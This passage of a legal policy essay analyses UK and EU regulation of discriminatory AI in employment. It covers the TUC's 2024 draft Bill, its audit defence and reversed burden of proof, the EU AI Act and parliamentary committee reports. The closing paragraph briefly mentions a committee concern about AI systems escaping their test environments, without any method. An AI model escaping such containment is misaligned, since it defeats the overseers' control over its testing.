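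The example leaves out what N's annual assessments found. If they showed that women regularly got worse projects and N did nothing, a tribunal ought to reject the defence. But N could argue that section 136(3B) requires only that its safeguards were "designed" to remove the risk of discrimination, and that they were.

Employer B gives a manager an AI tool to help him make decisions. He treats its output as one of five factors and dismisses a junior employee, who claims that both the tool and the manager discriminated. The tool is opaque, so B cannot prove that it did not discriminate. B also cannot prove that the manager considered the other four factors fairly. B had audited the tool and required managers to record their reasons and show that prejudice had not influenced them. But it had no process for checking that they did so, so its defence fails.

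The employee wins without having to produce evidence of prejudice. If the manager had not used the tool, the employee would have had to satisfy the first stage of section 136. An employer could reasonably object that consulting software on one factor should not change who has to prove the manager's motives for the other four. The rule might also discourage employers from using tools that make managers' decisions fairer.

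### Claimants who would be worse off

The audit defence is available even against a claimant with strong evidence. Suppose the woman at Employer N obtained figures showing that women were twice as likely as men to get inferior projects, and N could not justify the difference. Under the current law she would have a good claim for indirect discrimination, however carefully N had chosen its software. Under the Bill, N might accept her figures and still win because of its audit.

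Another example in the notes raises the same problem. Employer C uses an audited AI system to recommend pay. After checking that the recommendations look reasonable, a manager pays a woman less than a man. C cannot say exactly why the system recommended different amounts, but its monitoring shows no general pattern of lower pay for women. According to the notes, C has a defence. If the two employees do equal work, the woman would probably do better under current equal pay law, which requires the employer to show that the difference is due to something other than sex.

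The Bill would therefore help people who have little evidence and whose employers did not audit their software, but disadvantage some people who have good evidence and whose employers did. That might be reasonable, because most claimants lack evidence and an audit could prevent discrimination against people who would never have sued. But the drafters do not discuss this harm in their notes, and they could have reduced it. For example, they could have limited the defence to cases where the claimant had no evidence of their own, or let an audited employer lose the case but pay less compensation.

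### Suing the supplier

The woman at Employer N would also struggle to sue its supplier. Section 136(3C) preserves only the claims she already has against the supplier. The Equality Act's rules on services protect people who seek a service, and the supplier's customer was N. The Act also forbids knowingly helping another person to discriminate, but the supplier may not have known what its software was doing.

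Under the 2021 proposal she could have taken the supplier to a tribunal, where the supplier would have had to show that it had taken all reasonable steps. The drafters do not explain in the notes why they dropped this. The law firm Linklaters' *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like* presents the reversed burden as the Bill's answer to who should be liable when several companies have helped to make a tool. The reversed burden addresses the employer's liability but leaves the supplier's largely unchanged.

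A company that runs its own software on an employer's behalf would be more exposed to claims. The notes describe a recruitment website, based in Germany, whose AI tool is more likely to show better-paid jobs to white men. They suggest that a black jobseeker in the UK who missed an advert could sue the website as the employer's agent. If the website had built the tool itself, it could not use the audit defence. A victim could therefore get compensation from a developer that operated its software, but not from one that only sold it. That distinction seems a poor guide to who was responsible for the bias.

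The woman at Employer N would keep her right to human reconsideration, and could complain to a tribunal if N refused it. Reconsideration might be more useful to her than compensation, because she still works there and wants better projects.

### Proving a negative

The notes treat an employer as unable to disprove discrimination by a system it cannot explain. This is probably too pessimistic, because an employer can test software without understanding how it works. It could submit the same CV twice, changing only the details that suggest the applicant's sex, or compare the software's decisions about large numbers of men and women. Similar results would be good evidence that the software did not discriminate by sex. If the results differed, the employer could still try to justify the difference.

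Such tests are much harder in a small workforce, or if the employer does not know which applicants are disabled. To defend itself in Case Study B, the employer might need interviews with many people who had the applicant's condition.

*Is the UK’s pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable*, by another law firm, CMS, suggests that employers worried about the burden of proof "may find some relief" in the audit defence. Smaller employers might find little, because they would have to audit every stage of the value chain, which under clause 4 includes how the developer acquired its training data and how it chose and tested its model. Few could do this without the supplier's help, and a small customer has little power to insist on it. Certification would be easier to obtain, but clause 40 does not specify that it is enough.

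### Adapting a purchased system

An employer that modifies the software it buys loses the defence, but the Bill does not define "modify". Clause 4 includes retraining and configuration among the steps in developing a system. An employer that retrained recruitment software on its own staff records would probably have modified it, and one that only adjusted the settings might have too. Since businesses routinely configure the software they buy, treating configuration as modification could deny the defence to many of the employers it was meant to help.

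The condition could also discourage employers from fixing bias. An employer that found bias in an audit and corrected the model itself would lose the defence. To keep it, the employer would have to ask the supplier to make the change. An exception for changes that reduce discrimination would have avoided this.

Clause 40(3) also removes the defence if the employer uses the system for a purpose that was not envisaged when the employer acquired it. This is easier to support, because an audit of software that schedules shifts provides little evidence of whether the same software can fairly select people for redundancy.

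### What became of the Bill

The TUC's Bill needed more work, although the TUC described it as "ready to go" and said that it could quickly become law. Several limits on compensation appear only as "£xx", and three of the sections it would add to trade union law have the same number.

Parliament has not enacted the draft bill. The Employment Rights Act 2025, the Labour government's main reform of employment law, does not include the draft bill's rules on AI. The government also promised an Equality (Race and Disability) Bill in July 2024, but the plans it announced then were about equal pay and pay gap reporting. The nearest equivalent to clause 18 is the right under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to contest a decision, but clause 18 would also apply where a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision.

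Some of the Bill's ideas returned in 2026, when the government consulted on technology that monitors workers. That August, TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* reported that employers might have to consult their staff before introducing it. In *Labour’s workplace AI rules need a worker challenge right*, a comment article for the news site LabourList, Tsipursky (2026) argued that telling workers about a system would not protect them unless they could also challenge its decisions. He wanted employers to preserve the evidence behind a disputed decision and to delay serious consequences until a human had reviewed it. The 2024 Bill provides for human review but does not generally require employers to preserve the evidence or delay the consequences. Preserving evidence would be particularly useful in a discrimination claim, because the employer may have updated its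 software by the time of the hearing.

A survey of British call centres in telecoms and finance gives some support to the Bill's approach. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3% of respondents faced constant voice recording, typically combined with software that analyses the emotional tone of calls. Workers felt less negative about these tools where managers could correct mistakes and workers could challenge their scores. But employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the technology. The Bill might not have changed that, because it requires employers to consult a month before they start making high-risk decisions, and they may already have bought the system by then.

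Green (2026) reports in *Unions back motion calling for second Employment Rights Bill* that in September 2026 unions backed a motion calling for further employment legislation. A second Bill would give the TUC another chance to press for its AI proposals, including reversing the burden of proof.

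## His assessment of the UK's pro-innovation approach and the EU AI Act

The 2024 Bill relies mainly on rights that a worker could enforce in a tribunal. Neither the UK nor the EU regulates AI chiefly in that way. In 2023 the UK government published non-binding principles for existing regulators to follow. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems much like other products. Suppliers must meet certain requirements before they sell a system, and public authorities enforce them. Allen and Masters regard the EU as well ahead of the UK, although the AI Act gives individual victims of discrimination much less than their own proposals would.

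### The 2020 report for equality bodies

Allen and Masters set out what they wanted from regulators before either regime existed. In 2019 Equinet commissioned them to study how AI would affect the work of its members, the European equality bodies. They surveyed the members and met some of them in Paris, Brussels and Berlin. In *Regulating for an Equal AI* (2020), they concluded that Europe had no law aimed specifically at discriminatory AI, but that its existing equality laws could deal with many cases. They tested this on four examples: the gym's changing-room software, facial recognition, risk scores in the welfare system and the UK's automated checks on immigration status.

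They also noted a gap in EU law, which prohibits race and sex discrimination at work and in services, but prohibits discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. A disabled person refused a loan by an algorithm would therefore have to rely on national law, which in many countries goes further.

Governments and companies were then publishing many sets of ethical principles for AI. Allen and Masters argued that these could help determine whether indirect discrimination was unlawful. The principles would probably matter most to justification, because an organisation that ignored widely accepted standards on accuracy or human oversight would find it harder to show that its system was proportionate. The argument is plausible, but such principles are often vague and do not bind a court.

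Allen and Masters made 30 recommendations, 17 of them to equality bodies. They said each body should have a team that follows developments in AI, and should consider employing data scientists. It should also find out where organisations in its country use AI, consider bringing test cases, and work with other regulators. Governments should fund this work and develop a legal requirement for transparency, such as a public register of the state's AI systems.

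In an introduction written with Equinet's chair, Allen and Masters observed that the European Commission's early plans for regulating AI mostly addressed the "supply side", meaning developers and sellers. They were more concerned with whether the people affected could find out what had happened to them and enforce their rights.

According to Equinet's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, the 2020 report "laid the groundwork" for the network's later work on AI. Equinet (2022) drew on it when commenting on the draft AI Act. An academic article, *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination*, also uses the report, but points out that AI causes other problems, such as mass surveillance, that equality bodies cannot deal with alone.

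Lack of funding may be a bigger obstacle. Local Government Lawyer reports that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission said it lacked the resources to regulate AI as it would like. EU countries had until June 2026 to implement two directives that require them to fund their equality bodies adequately, but these do not apply in Britain.

### The UK's five principles

The UK government set out its approach in a white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked regulators to apply five principles:

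- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable.
- People should be able to find out, as far as is appropriate, when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions.
- AI systems should treat people fairly.
- Someone should be clearly responsible for each system.
- People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

Each regulator would interpret the principles for its own field. The government said that fairness included not producing outcomes that breach the Equality Act.

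Allen and Masters's main objection, set out in the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings* (2024), was that a regulator cannot base its decisions on these principles "if they are not within its statutory powers". They thought Parliament would probably have to amend the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, which already requires many regulators to have regard to general principles such as proportionality and consistency.

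The objection is strongest where a principle goes beyond existing law. For example, no British regulator has a general power to penalise an employer merely for using software that nobody can explain. The objection is weaker for discrimination, which is already unlawful and which the Equality and Human Rights Commission has powers to act against, so the fairness principle adds little there, with or without legal force. The government had also said in the white paper that it expected to introduce a duty on regulators later to have due regard to the principles, but even that duty would not have given a rejected job applicant grounds to sue.

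The principles could still have an indirect effect, judging by Allen and Masters's 2020 argument about ethics. If an employer had ignored the government's advice on explaining decisions, a tribunal might be less willing to accept that the employer's software was a proportionate way of choosing staff.

Allen and Masters also regretted that the Equality and Human Rights Commission was not a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, though they acknowledged that the forum did speak to it. The forum's four members regulate competition, data protection, communications and financial services. It was about to launch an advice service for businesses developing AI, so a company planning to sell recruitment software could get joint advice from four regulators, none of which is responsible for enforcing the Equality Act.

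### The government's case for waiting

In February 2024 the government confirmed that it would not legislate yet, though it accepted that every country would eventually need to, "once understanding of risk has matured". In the meantime it promised guidance on AI in recruitment and more money for regulators. It described employment law and the specialist tribunals as a strong foundation for protecting workers.

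Waiting made some sense for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which became popular while the EU was negotiating the AI Act and forced the EU to add new rules. The case for waiting is much weaker for recruitment software. Allen and Masters had described the risk of discrimination in 2018, and the government's own Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a review of algorithmic bias in 2020. Allen was one of three independent advisers to that review, according to the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW, 2020). A fellow adviser supported the review's findings but thought it should have called for new legislation. Tribunals are of limited use to people who cannot get the evidence to bring a claim.

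Regulators have since suggested that legal powers are only part of the problem. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that they told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that they needed more funding and closer cooperation. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. The regulators' evidence qualifies Allen and Masters's objection about powers but supports their complaint about the forum.

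### What the AI Act requires

In the same Discrimination Law Association article, Allen and Masters explained that the AI Act regulates systems according to risk. It bans a few uses and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment. In the Act, "high-risk" refers to a listed type of system, whereas in the 2024 Bill it refers to a decision's effect on a worker. The Act's list includes software that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates, so it would cover both the STEM advert and the video interview.

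The supplier of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, use good-quality data, keep technical documents, and design the system so that it logs its activity and humans can oversee it. Allen and Masters had tried to bring training data within section 19 as a provision, criterion or practice. The AI Act instead requires the supplier to examine the data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent it.

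Employers must also assign a competent person to oversee the system, tell workers and applicants that they are using it, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. The logs could be valuable evidence in a discrimination claim if the claimant acts quickly enough.

Allen and Masters wrote that the duties for high-risk systems would apply 36 months after the Act was adopted. In the final version, the 36-month period applied only to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. The duties for employment systems were due to apply 24 months after the Act entered into force, on 2 August 2026.

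Less than a week before that deadline, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties. They will now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027 and to the regulated products from 2 August 2028. Employers and suppliers will have had 40 months to prepare, even longer than Allen and Masters expected. In December 2025, Janis Wong of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that organisations were worried about the lack of technical standards and guidance, and about how each country would enforce the Act.

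### Technical standards and bias

Technical standards matter because the AI Act's requirements are broad, and a supplier has to know, for example, how thoroughly to check its data. If it follows a European standard that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Allen and Masters took part in discussions about certification with the European standards bodies in 2022.

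They were "somewhat sceptical" that one international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could detect and eliminate bias. They gave no reasons, but the doubt is well founded. It is a management standard that requires a company to have policies on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and review its performance. It does not limit how differently a product may treat men and women, so a company could be properly certified and still sell biased software.

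A standard that tested the software itself would be more useful, but its drafters would have to choose a measure of fairness. A system can satisfy one reasonable measure and fail another, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. A standard also could not settle whether an employer was justified in using a system that disadvantaged women.

This creates some tension with the TUC's 2024 Bill, under which complying with approved technical standards helps an employer establish its audit defence. A tribunal would need to ask what a certificate covered before giving it much weight.

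The AI Act has a similar weakness, because suppliers of employment systems normally assess their own compliance, with no outside check before the system goes on sale. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on what authorities and affected people can do afterwards.

### What a rejected applicant could do

If the disabled man in Case Study B applied for a job in an EU country after the high-risk duties took effect, Article 86 would let him ask the employer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in its decision and the main elements of that decision. He would have this right even though a manager made the final choice. The 2024 Bill offers him a similar right but, unlike Article 86, sets a 28-day deadline and makes an exception where an explanation is not reasonably practicable.

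The AI Act also helps the employer give a useful answer, because the supplier must design the system so that employers can interpret its results. The Bill puts no comparable duty on suppliers. But an explanation of one man's rejection would still not show how other disabled applicants had scored.

Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documents the Act requires if they need them for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone broke equality law, these bodies can ask the authority that supervises AI products to arrange a test of the system. This is close to what Allen and Masters asked for in 2020, which was that equality bodies have adequate powers and access to technical experts. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission can already demand documents during a formal inquiry or investigation,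 but British law does not require suppliers to create the kind of documents that the AI Act requires.

The applicant might also benefit from the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Digital Omnibus did not delay. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited employers in the EU from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment. But the supplier could argue that its software measured facial movements without inferring emotions from them.

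The 2024 Bill would prohibit using emotion recognition to the detriment of a worker or jobseeker. The EU ban is stricter because nobody has to prove harm. It would probably prevent an EU employer from analysing the emotional tone of its workers' voices, which many of the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi surveyed do.

The AI Act is weakest on individual remedies. The applicant can complain to the supervising authority, which can fine the company, but the Act does not entitle him to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

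He would therefore have to sue under national equality law, where he would still need enough evidence to shift the burden of proof. The AI Act would make that evidence easier to find and the 2024 Bill would reduce the need for it, so a country could sensibly adopt both approaches.

Some British claimants may benefit indirectly from the EU's rules. Wong told the Joint Committee that the AI Act can apply to British organisations whose systems produce results used in the EU. A British supplier that sells the same recruitment software in the UK and the EU would have to prepare documents under the Act, and a tribunal could order it to disclose the relevant ones.

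### The Council of Europe convention

Allen and Masters also looked to the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the UK still belongs after Brexit. When they wrote in March 2024, the Council was completing a convention on AI with principles on equality, transparency and accountability. They expected the European Court of Human Rights to base its assessment of AI cases on the convention's standards. This probably overstates the convention's role, because the Court decides whether a country has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. It may use the AI convention as a guide, but it does not enforce it.

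The UK signed the AI convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it. Even after ratification, people could not rely on the convention directly in a British court unless Parliament passed legislation allowing it. The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that UK law probably needed some amendments to make private companies respect human rights when they use AI.

### Parliament's call for an AI Bill

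Allen and Masters had earlier contributed to the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's 2022 report on technology in the justice system, according to Cloisters' *Robin Allen QC and Dee Masters contribute to new report*. The committee called for a new national regulator and a compulsory register of algorithms used by the public sector, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. The register resembles one that Allen and Masters had suggested to European governments two years before.

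The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation, but only for developers of "the most powerful" AI models. Such a law might not have affected ordinary recruitment software. By October 2026 the government had still not introduced it (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Hansard (2026) records a call in the House of Lords in June 2026 for a much broader, principles-based Bill covering every sector.

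The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its own inquiry in July 2025. It received more than 70 written submissions and questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in February 2026. In September the committee concluded that existing law could not deal adequately with AI's risks to human rights. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises its recommendations, which include a new AI Bill, a single independent regulator, and compulsory transparency about systems that significantly affect people. Some high-risk systems would need approval before use, which is stricter than the self-assessment the EU allows for employment software. Rijo adds that the committee wants to ban emotional inference and give full effect to the Council of Europe convention.

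The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee would require everyone in the supply chain to take care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. Its position on suppliers is closer to Allen and Masters's 2021 proposal to let workers sue anyone in the value chain than to the 2024 Bill.

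The committee's summary does not propose reversing the burden of proof. At least one submission, *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights*, had proposed this to help victims of algorithmic discrimination. Neither Allen nor Masters is among the witnesses the committee lists for its 2026 hearings, so the similarities do not show that either of them influenced its conclusions.

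The government has not committed to the committee's Bill. In a letter to another committee nine days after the report came out, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government then missed the 14 November deadline for responding to the report, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Gina Neff, who had co-chaired the advisory committee for the TUC's Bill, signed the joint letter.

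Four days after the deadline, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a separate report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It includes a chapter on digital rights but concentrates on the most capable AI models and on risks such as systems escaping their test environments. If ministers legislate only for those risks, the resulting law could change little for someone rejected by recruitment software.
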